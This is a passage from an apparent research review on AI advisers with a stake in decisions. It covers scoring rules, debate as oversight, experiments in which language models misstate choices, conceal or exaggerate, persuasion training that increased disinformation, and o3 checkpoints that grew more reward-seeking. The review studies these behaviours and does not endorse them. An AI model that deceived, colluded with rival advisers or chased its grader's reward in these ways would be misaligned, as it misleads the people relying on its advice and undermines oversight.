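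These results concern the worst cases, and one equilibrium is often easy to find. If each state of the world has a single best action and every adviser reveals the state, no adviser can change the decision by acting alone. Hossain and colleagues show that the advisers don't need to be able to describe the whole state. Four advisers who can each send only yes or no can together identify the best of eight actions, using a code that still works if any one of them departs from it.

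But advisers may prefer not to play the full-disclosure equilibrium. Hossain and colleagues used a neural network to search for alternatives and found policies that left some advisers better off than full disclosure did and none worse off. Under these policies, no adviser could gain by slightly changing its own policy. Advisers therefore have a reason to coordinate on revealing less.

An equilibrium only rules out gains from acting alone, so it doesn't prevent advisers from gaining by agreeing to act together. The three drug makers could agree not to mention exercise even when exercise would be much better for the patient. Advisers may not need an explicit agreement. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when advisers speak in turn, each may withhold something it would like to reveal because it expects the others to respond by revealing something worse. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their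 assumption of fixed policies may become less suitable as AI agents keep more memory and adapt over time. An agent would also need memory and the ability to adapt to punish a rival for breaking an agreement.

### Paying each adviser for beating its rival

The decision maker can create a conflict of interest between advisers by scoring them against each other. Under Hudson's joint scoring rule, each adviser's reward is its own accuracy score minus its rival's, or minus the average of its rivals' scores if there are several. Hudson designed it to address the problem Othman and Sandholm identified, in which an adviser rewarded for accuracy steers the decision towards a predictable option.

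Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit deciding whether a patient needs extra care. The patient has a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. Suppose the hospital pays for accuracy using the quadratic rule with b = 100.

1. With a single adviser, honesty leads to extra care and an expected payment of 84. If the adviser falsely forecasts a 95% chance of death with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The adviser is then paid for its honest forecast of 90% without extra care and expects 91.
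2. Now the hospital asks two advisers with the same information and pays each the difference between their scores. If both are honest, the difference is zero whichever treatment the hospital chooses. Making the outcome more predictable would raise both scores equally, so neither adviser gains from it.
3. For each treatment, the hospital acts on the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one adviser claims that extra care carries a 95% risk and the other honestly says 20%, the hospital provides it. The lying adviser expects to lose 100 × 0.75², or about 56.
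4. To prevent extra care, an adviser would have to claim that the risk without it is below 20%. Its forecast for the treatment chosen would then be wrong by at least 70 points, at an expected cost of at least 49.

The proof that every equilibrium leads to the best option starts with payments that add up to zero. An honest adviser never expects to lose, because no rival can expect a higher score than a forecaster who reports the true probability. Since every adviser can expect at least zero by reporting honestly, and the total is zero, each must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.

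If the advisers overstate a bad option so much that the decision maker chooses it, one of them could report honestly on that option without changing the choice, because the decision maker would still act on another adviser's exaggerated forecast. The honest adviser would expect a positive payment, so the original reports cannot be an equilibrium. If an adviser instead understates the best option, another can report honestly, get that option chosen and again expect to be paid. So in any equilibrium, the advisers are honest about the best option and the decision maker chooses it.

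Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this. Ordinary competition for accuracy is unlikely to produce such a rule, so developers would have to adopt one deliberately.

The method can handle long lists of options, because the decision maker can split the list in half, ask which half to keep and repeat. A choice among 1,000 options takes about ten comparisons. Honesty about the rejected options is harder to secure, because advisers have no reason to lie about them but are not penalized for small errors. A decision maker could fix this by always choosing an option on which the advisers disagree, but then even a small forecasting error could determine the decision.

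A decision maker who is unwilling to discard the less favourable forecast can average the forecasts instead. This also works with two advisers if the decision maker cares about expected utility, but it can fail with three. Suppose the best option has a 90% chance of success and another has a 60% chance, but all three advisers report 0% for the best option and 60% for the other. A single adviser can at most change their reports to 100% and 0%, which brings the averages to 33% and 40%, so the decision maker still picks the worse option. Two advisers acting together could correct the decision and profit at the third's expense. Hudson proves that averaging works for larger groups if advisers can cooperate in this way.

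The main theorem assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Suppose one adviser knows that solar energy has a 30% chance of making a profit, while its rival mistakenly believes the chance is 50%, and both believe that wind has a 40% chance. The better-informed adviser expects to gain 100 × 0.2², or 4, if the company chooses solar, and nothing if it chooses wind, so it prefers solar, the worse option. Chen and colleagues found the same motive in decision markets. Hudson accepts that relaxing the assumption of shared knowledge is important, but considers the problem less serious when both forecasts come from the same model.

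In the toy experiment, Hudson created the rivals in two ways. One method scored the model against a fixed copy of its own forecast. The other randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two different, competing forecasts. Both kept the model from learning to manipulate, and its accuracy across all eight actions continued to rise. The second method was better at undoing manipulation that a model had already learned, possibly because small disagreements between the forecasts create an incentive to test the action that the more accurate one favors. The experiment used a small network in a simulated world, so it is evidence that the method can work in training, but it provides little evidence about advisers with different information and owners.

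Joint scoring removes the motive that accuracy payments create, but an adviser may still have a stake in the decision. If two treatments carry risks of 20% and 25%, an adviser with a stake in the worse one can get it chosen by understating its risk by just over five percentage points. At b = 100, this costs the adviser about 0.25. The honest rival collects that amount but can't prevent the lie, because the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast. An adviser whose stake is much above 0.25 therefore gains by lying.

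Common ownership is even more damaging. If one operator collects both advisers' payments, the payments add up to zero whatever the advisers report. The operator loses nothing if both lie, so even the smallest stake in the decision can determine the forecast. The advisers therefore need separate owners, or a developer has to train them so that neither benefits from the other's score.

### Paying for a detail that changes the decision

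Honest forecasts can still mislead if the adviser chooses what to forecast. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its old software. The table shows how likely each outcome is and how much the company values it.

| Outcome | Value | With the old software | With the new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
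| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software has the higher expected value, 7.6 against 7.45 for the new software. If the adviser combines the two successful outcomes into one category, and the company assumes they are equally likely, the old software still looks better. If the adviser also combines the two kinds of failure, the old software appears to be worth 7.4 and the new software 7.75, so the company wrongly chooses the new software even though every number in the forecast is correct.

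A decision maker cannot rely on a single adviser to include the right details. Hudson and colleagues prove that no score for one adviser works for every decision. Sometimes none of the details matter and the best report leaves them all out, so that report must get the highest score. The adviser can then submit the same report when the details do matter, and the decision maker won't know what is missing.

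Their second-opinion mechanism uses a rival to find the omission. One adviser proposes a set of details, and a challenger may add more. The proposer scores higher for a simpler set but loses 4 points to the challenger if the added details change the decision. Suppose the simplicity score starts at 1 and falls by 1/24 with each detail. A proposer who offers one detail when a second would change the decision scores about −3, but would have scored 0.92 by offering both. In equilibrium, the proposer gives the simplest set for which no further details would change the decision, and the challenger adds nothing.

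This can require more detail than the decision needs, because the proposer must guard against additions that are true but misleading. In the rebuttal mechanism, the proposer can answer the challenger with further details, and the challenger pays a penalty if the answer restores the original decision. The proposer can therefore offer the simplest set of details that leads to the decision the group would make with full information. The payments in both mechanisms add up to zero to discourage collusion, though common ownership would defeat this safeguard too.

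Hudson and colleagues first tested the second-opinion mechanism on images of handwritten digits. A model chose which pixels to show to a judge, another neural network trained to recognise digits from partial images. After training, the model revealed an average of 34.9 of the 784 pixels, and the judge recognised about 98.6% of the digits. When the test used two digits at once and revealed the same pixel positions in both images, the average was 54.3.

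The selections were less robust than these figures suggest. The researchers added up to 32 more pixels, chosen to change the judge's decision as much as possible. Only 40.7% of the one-digit selections and 17.9% of the two-digit ones survived this test and led to the same decision as the full image. With harsher penalties and a stricter definition of a changed decision, the share for single digits rose to 90.6%, but the model then revealed 71.5 pixels. The original training therefore produced short and usually accurate selections, but a determined challenger could have overturned most of them.

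In a more practical experiment, Hudson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to write tests that would show which of two computer programs was better. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, saw the test results but not the programs. A plain request produced almost 14 tests on average. Strong demands for brevity cut this to just under two, but made the tests less useful. When the prompt described the rebuttal mechanism and its scores, Opus wrote an average of 2.5 tests and the judge was right 86% of the time. Prompts that described the scoring of either mechanism led to fewer tests and better decisions than the ordinary prompts. But no second adviser took part, so the improvement came only from describing a rival in the prompt.

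The researchers then trained eight open-weight models with actual second-opinion rewards. Six learned to use fewer tests. Accuracy fell significantly for one model and stayed about the same for the others. The smallest model failed to learn the task and used many more tests. None of the models had an outside stake, so the results show that the mechanisms can make advice more concise, but not that they can restrain an adviser with a stake in the decision.

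### Debate before a judge

Debate doesn't need an outcome, as scoring rules do, or details that the advisers can't fake, as the second-opinion mechanism does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems take turns arguing about a claim, and a human judge picks the winner. Each system's only goal is to win, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The hope, as Collina and colleagues put it, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best strategy.

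Debate rewards persuasion directly, so it helps the judge only if persuasion is easier for the side that is right. With a single adviser, the judge can't compare two sides, and a more persuasive adviser can make the judge less accurate. Suppose the adviser defends the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer otherwise, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The judge is right in 60% of cases. If training makes the adviser more persuasive and these acceptance rates rise to 95% and 90%, the judge is right in only 52.5%. In a debate, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates won by the side with the correct answer, so making both debaters more persuasive improves accuracy if it helps that side more.

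Khan, Hughes and colleagues found this effect in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models read a text that the judge could not see, and each defended a different answer to a question about it. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. When the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness, without using the correct answers, judges became better at identifying the truth.

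How much rival advisers help a judge depends on whether they have information the judge lacks. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that model judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not read, debate also beat having the judge answer alone. On other tasks, where the debaters had no extra information, the results of that comparison were mixed. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work.

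In the later paper *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with strong prior beliefs were more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. Hudson and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 that use debate during training to decide what to reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that, when another AI system does the scoring, debate makes models less likely to earn high scores in ways their developers did not intend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal find in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate also helps when the judge is less capable than the model it is scoring.

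These experiments give debate better empirical support than the other forms of competition, but in them one debater is usually assigned the correct answer. A real group may not know which answers to assign. If one system argues for drug A and another for drug B, neither has a reason to mention that exercise would be better than both.

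## Do language models behave as self-interested advisers?

The remedies described so far are meant for an adviser that weighs its stake in a decision against what it would lose by making a false report. If language models are honest whatever they stand to gain, the danger is smaller than the theory implies. Researchers can give a model a stake by stating it in the prompt, training the model with rewards, or leaving the model to infer it from the situation. Stating the stake makes it easiest to study, but the results are the hardest to interpret, because a model may pursue the stake only to follow instructions, or ignore it because it treats the payoff as a number with no consequences.

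### Models that know their own bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested the simplest cheap-talk model, the one behind the flood barrier example, on eight language models. They gave each language model the true figure, its payoff formula and its bias, and asked for one short message. In some prompts they told it to maximise its own payoff, while in others they said that accurate and honest communication was important. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Including later extensions, the researchers collected 39,569 responses.

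The listener was a statistical program trained on pairs of messages and true figures to estimate the true figure from a message. The researchers scored how informative the messages were, from 0 if they revealed nothing about the true figure to 1 if they revealed it to within a twentieth of the scale. The averages below leave out Llama 3.3, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Information the models conveyed |
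|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models conveyed less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at the largest bias they still conveyed about 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. People also reveal more than the theory predicts in these games, though by a smaller margin.

The models still exaggerated, reporting the true figure plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12, for example, a model that had the true figure of 0.40 would typically report 0.52. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports across all three versions of the prompt were within 0.002 of the true figure plus the bias, so the models exaggerated even when the prompt stressed honesty.

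The model gains nothing by exaggerating to this listener. The program learns that reports are 0.12 too high, subtracts 0.12 and chooses 0.40, the same choice it would have made if the model had reported honestly. If the model had sent the vague messages of the equilibrium instead, the listener would have made larger errors and the model's average loss would have more than tripled. Vague messages are the adviser's best choice only if the listener already interprets messages as it would in equilibrium.

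A listener who doesn't know about the bias and takes the number literally would choose exactly the action that best serves the model, but the same message wouldn't harm a listener who knows about the bias. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these models don't hide information in this game, but weak evidence that users can take their numbers at face value.

### Ability and inclination

Models might avoid the equilibrium strategy because they can't work it out. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries are. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without reasoning almost never stated a correct interval.

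The reasoning models might have recalled the formula for the boundaries, which is standard and probably appears in their training data. To check this, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, which suggests that it sometimes detected the error. No other model did so in more than 2% of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct number may have come from either calculation or recall.

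None of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium strategy without the hint, although they usually understood the game. When the researchers asked them separately what each side wanted, they answered correctly 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the other models. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are able to be strategically vague but not inclined to be.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is limited because vagueness would not have benefited the models. The hint increased the model's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. A self-interested adviser that understood its listener would also have revealed everything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show what the models would do where vagueness would reduce the model's loss, and say they would test this next.

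An error in the analysis first led the researchers to the opposite conclusion about the models' abilities. Their original program fitted a single straight line from the first number in each message to the true figures. That worked when the messages were plain numbers, but when the models were given the hint, many messages named intervals instead. The program converted "Interval 7" to 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" to 0.51, then treated both as values on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, yet the program detected only two intervals and gave an information score of 0.17. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, they found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value.

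They then checked the text of the messages against the correct intervals, without fitting anything. A third method, using only embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), failed in a different way. Embeddings don't preserve the value of a number such as 0.0592, so this method made messages that revealed almost everything look nearly uninformative. A study of whether an AI adviser is informative can therefore go wrong if it measures the messages through another model and nobody reads them.

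### When hiding information pays

*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) studies a game that does reward concealment. In the version it describes in most detail, three of four players know a secret word from a list of 16. The fourth, the chameleon, knows only the list, and nobody else knows who the chameleon is. Each player says one word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If the vote is right, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word. The informed players therefore need to give hints that the others can recognise but the chameleon can't use.

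When GPT-5 played all the roles, the informed players identified the chameleon in 64% of games but never won, because their hints had revealed the secret word. They would have done better by ignoring the word and always voting for the first player. That player is the chameleon a quarter of the time and then guesses wrong 15 times in 16, so this strategy wins about 23% of games. Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also revealed too much.

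The prompt stated the models' stake by telling them what counted as winning. Even strong instructions to conceal made little difference. But when the researchers directly adjusted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with concealment, the chameleon guessed the word less often. This suggests that the models revealed too much because they were bad at judging what others could infer, not because they were reluctant to hide things. An operator can't rely on this lack of skill to last, because further training could remove it.

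Some language models can already solve well-defined mathematical problems about persuasion. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave several models standard persuasion problems with known answers, and OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 solved them reliably. The researchers then used these two models to calculate equilibria in new problems. An operator who wanted a good persuasion policy could therefore ask a model to work one out, even if the model would not look for one on its own.

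### Deception that nobody asked for

A listener in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game could undo the exaggeration by subtracting a constant, but lies are harder to undo in some other games. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models choose between A and B and send a message to another player, who also chose A or B. In the main game, the model earned points if the choices matched, and the other player earned points if they differed. A model that had chosen A could gain by claiming to have chosen B, because a trusting opponent would then choose A. The prompt gave the points but did not mention deception.

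Every model misstated its choice in at least some versions of the game. To test whether they did so for a reason, Taylor and Bergen changed one feature at a time and ran each version 144 times per model.

| What changed | Models that misstated their choice significantly less often |
|---|---|
| Nobody could earn any points | 11 of 18 |
| The other player had already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt added "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 8 of 18 |
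| Both players did best by cooperating | 4 of 18 |

The second comparison is the most relevant to advice. It keeps the facts and the points the same, but the message can no longer affect the other player's choice. An adviser that lies less in this case is responding to the effect of its words, which distinguishes persuading from predicting.

The highest rate of false messages in the main game was about one half. This matches the theory, which predicts that messages will reveal nothing when interests are opposed, as happens when they are false exactly half the time. Messages from a player who always lied would be as informative as messages from one who always told the truth. Taylor and Bergen mention this match but say that much stronger evidence would be needed to show that the models reason this way.

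Models that were better at reasoning tended to lie more selectively. Taylor and Bergen measured how much more often each model misstated its choice when points were at stake than when they weren't. Across models, this difference correlated with scores on two reasoning tests at 0.57 and 0.53. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small also misstated their choices more often than the ordinary versions did. These comparisons can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in how developers trained the models.

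The study has other limits. Most of the models are several generations old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family. Such games are common in economics texts, so the models may have reproduced strategies from their training data. The results may also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Taylor and Bergen told Llama 3 70B more explicitly what the other player knew, it misstated its choice much less often. Bluffing in a competitive game, where both sides expect it, also differs from misleading someone who has asked for advice.

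Models can also act on a stake that nobody has given them. In a study by So and Imas, models gave investment advice that protected a chief executive's bonus. This setting is closer to real advice than a game is, but the models had to infer the stake, so it is harder to tell what they were pursuing.

### Training a model to persuade

When researchers instruct a model to persuade or reward it for doing so, the results are clearer. Cheng and You told models to persuade another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, of a position on a controversial claim. Llama gave its opinion on a seven-point scale before and after. The table shows how far its opinion moved towards that position, averaged over 475 claims.

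| Persuader | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A single message had little effect, but the better models did much better when they could respond to the listener. They also varied their messages more from round to round. Tests of a single message may therefore understate what an adviser can do in a conversation.

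Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on about 2,700 examples. Its reward depended only on how far the listener's opinion moved in the intended direction, not on whether the claim was true. The model therefore had the same kind of stake as an adviser that wants a project approved whatever the facts. The next table shows the results of one of the two training methods they tried; the other produced similar gains.

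| Listener | One message, before and after training | Three rounds, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01, 0.03 | 0.21, 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61, 0.71 | 0.80, 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21, 1.45 | 1.34, 1.67 |

Although the model trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, it also became more persuasive with the other two listeners, so it had not simply learned one listener's weaknesses. But the gains were modest and left it well behind DeepSeek-R1, which had no such training. Cheng and You found that models of all sizes relied mainly on evidence, credibility and the likely impact of a decision. Their classification describes the style of the arguments but doesn't show whether the evidence was accurate or what the persuader left out.

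In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences in three settings and found that the models' content became less accurate.

| What the training rewarded | Improvement | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

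Training gave the models a stake that conflicted with their prompt, which explicitly told them to remain truthful. El and Zou rewarded success with the audience, not deception itself, but deception increased along with small gains in sales and votes. The percentages are relative to the level before training, so disinformation could almost triple and still make up a small share of posts. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that a trained stake can override an instruction to be honest.

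### Does ordinary training create a stake?

Many developers train their models with reinforcement learning, though most don't train them to win elections. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the model's outputs. The model could learn from this to do the task well, or it could become a reward-seeker, which does whatever it believes the grader will reward.

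Different goals are hard to tell apart when they lead to the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, but nobody could have seen the difference until the coin was somewhere else.

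Changing a model's beliefs about its grader isn't enough to reveal its motive. If a programming model learns that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop and starts writing loops that way, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users prefer the same style. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), therefore tests cases where the grader rewards one thing and users or developers want another. The researchers train the model on invented documents, some describing what the grader rewards and others describing what users or developers want, and then measure how often the model follows each.

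Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3 from different stages of one training run. Apollo Research, the safety organisation that carried out the study with OpenAI, describes the run as focused on capabilities. The run included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. The stake here came from training, and the researchers inferred it from the model's choices.

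It isn't yet clear how general this result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Training differed in many ways between o3 and Olmo 3, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

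Whether a reward-seeking adviser is dangerous depends on what its graders reward. If they reward answers that users like, it gains by pleasing users. If they reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, it has a reason to forecast honestly as long as its forecasts affect nothing. But once its forecasts influence decisions, it is the score-maximising adviser described in the theory of accuracy payments, and it gains by steering the group towards options whose outcomes are easy to predict. A model that had only learned to report what it expects would not have this incentive.

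Researchers have begun to study why training makes some traits more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as

covariance of the trait with reward / average reward.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers leave out unfavourable evidence. Nobody intends to reward omission, but graders give these answers an average reward of 0.7 and the others 0.5 because the incomplete answers sound more confident. Suppose also that each training step makes answers more common in proportion to their reward. The covariance between omission and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, and the average reward is 0.54. The share of incomplete answers therefore rises by 0.032/0.54, or about six points, to 26% after one step, and reaches 88% after ten.

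A trait can spread even if it doesn't cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking* reports a simulation in which a hidden quality of each action determined the reward, and a separate trait was merely correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. It could not spread if no action displayed it at the start. This offers one explanation for El and Zou's results, since deception could increase just by tending to accompany success with the audience.

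*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If a developer divides the same training among 100 tasks instead of one, a trick that works on only one task gets a hundredth of the practice, while the habit of working out what the grader wants gets practice on all of them. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, also led to the hypothesis that diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even when a model rarely reasons that way at first.

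If this is right, the general-purpose models that groups are most likely to consult have had the kind of training most likely to produce reward-seeking. But the prediction is only that this training pushes models towards reward-seeking, and developers can push the other way. OpenAI researchers found in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on various other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but found much weaker effects in two other models. They suggest that their training data may not have been good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

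### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments makes a model choose between a reward for accuracy and a stake in the decision. It would be fairly easy to build one that does from the approval example. A model sees the results of several tests of known reliability, so anyone can calculate the correct probability that a project will succeed. The model reports a forecast, and a simulated council approves the project if the forecast is at least 50%. During training, the model receives the quadratic payment with b at 100, plus a bonus s whenever the council approves.

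The researchers would train separate copies of the model with different values of the bonus, s. A copy trained with no bonus would show how often the model makes honest mistakes. If the model is a self-interested adviser, it should exaggerate over a range of beliefs that doubles in width each time the bonus quadruples. If it is honest by disposition, it should report the correct probability whatever the bonus. If it treats the bonus as a hint about what its developers want, it might exaggerate by about the same amount whether the bonus is large or small.

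Random outcomes could hide these differences. When the bonus is 1 and the correct probability is 42%, lying raises the expected reward by 0.36, while the reward for an honest report has a standard deviation of about 8. It would take roughly 1,900 rewarded forecasts of this kind for the advantage of lying to reach two standard errors. The researchers could avoid this problem by basing the reward on the expected score instead of the actual one, since they know the correct probability.

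With enough training, almost any model will learn to earn the bonus on the projects it has practised on, so success on those projects would prove little. The researchers should test the model on unfamiliar decisions, such as medical treatments or flood barriers, and change the council's threshold while keeping the evidence the same. If the forecasts change with the threshold, the model has learned to persuade.

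Two variations would connect the results to the earlier studies. In one, the researchers would state the bonus in the prompt without training the model on it, to test whether experiments with stated stakes predict what trained models do. In the other, the model could report a range instead of a single number, and the council would approve if the middle of the range was at least 50%. A model that believed the probability was 42% could then win approval with a true report of "between 40% and 60%". If the payment for accuracy penalised only ranges that missed the correct probability, the model would benefit from being vague.

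## Do people and groups of models discount a persuasive adviser?

An adviser's stake in a decision does less harm if its audience takes that stake into account. The theory's limits on what a persuasive adviser can achieve apply only if the decision maker reasons correctly and knows the adviser's motive.

Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for how people guard against misinformation. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Listeners can judge the source, by asking whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, or the content, by asking whether the message fits what they already know. Real audiences often don't know the adviser's motive, so they have to judge the content.

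### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on 76,977 UK adults in which 19 language models tried to change people's minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9.4 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

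Tailoring the messages to the person added only about 0.4 points. The best strategy was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points. These conversations contained about 22 checkable claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate.

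Persuasion increased with the number of claims, whether or not they were true. When told to make things up, Llama 3.1 405B made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. In the theory, a penalty for lying limits how far an adviser exaggerates, but these audiences imposed almost no penalty.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human experts, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. When an AI system had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants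 were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

A group could therefore weaken a persuasive AI adviser with a word limit and a delay between messages. But participants also felt they learned less from the limited AI, and the same limits would restrict an honest adviser. The effect of the unlimited AI shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that decline does little to help a group that votes on the same day.

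### Advice with a right answer

Political opinions have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether people changed their minds too much. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Each question had two options, and a chat partner argued for one of them. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading. A random draw for each question decided whether the partner had to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

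In 67.5% of cases, quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The difference was largest when the persuader argued for the wrong answer, which worked 45.7% of the time for Claude and 35.4% for people. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. The table shows the share of correct answers, and its last column is a simple average of the previous two columns.

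| Partner | Quiz takers with no partner | Partner argues for the right answer | Partner argues for the wrong answer | Average with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

A decision maker who reasons correctly never does worse on average with advice than without it, because they can always ignore the advice. The people with human partners did about as well as people who worked alone. Those with AI partners did worse, although the gap for Claude is small enough to be due to chance.

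Quiz takers became somewhat harder to mislead with practice. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, its success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, but it did not clearly fall when Claude argued for the right one. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Compliance with human partners showed no similar drop. Cai and Wang's receivers, by contrast, did not clearly improve with practice. This kind of learning requires repeated questions on which the adviser is sometimes obviously wrong, so it does not protect against an adviser that is honest on small matters and lies only on a large one.

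### Telling people what the adviser wants

People take motives into account when they know them. For example, *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that people find scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether disclosure has the same effect on AI persuasion.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. Another saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the instruction to hide its aim.

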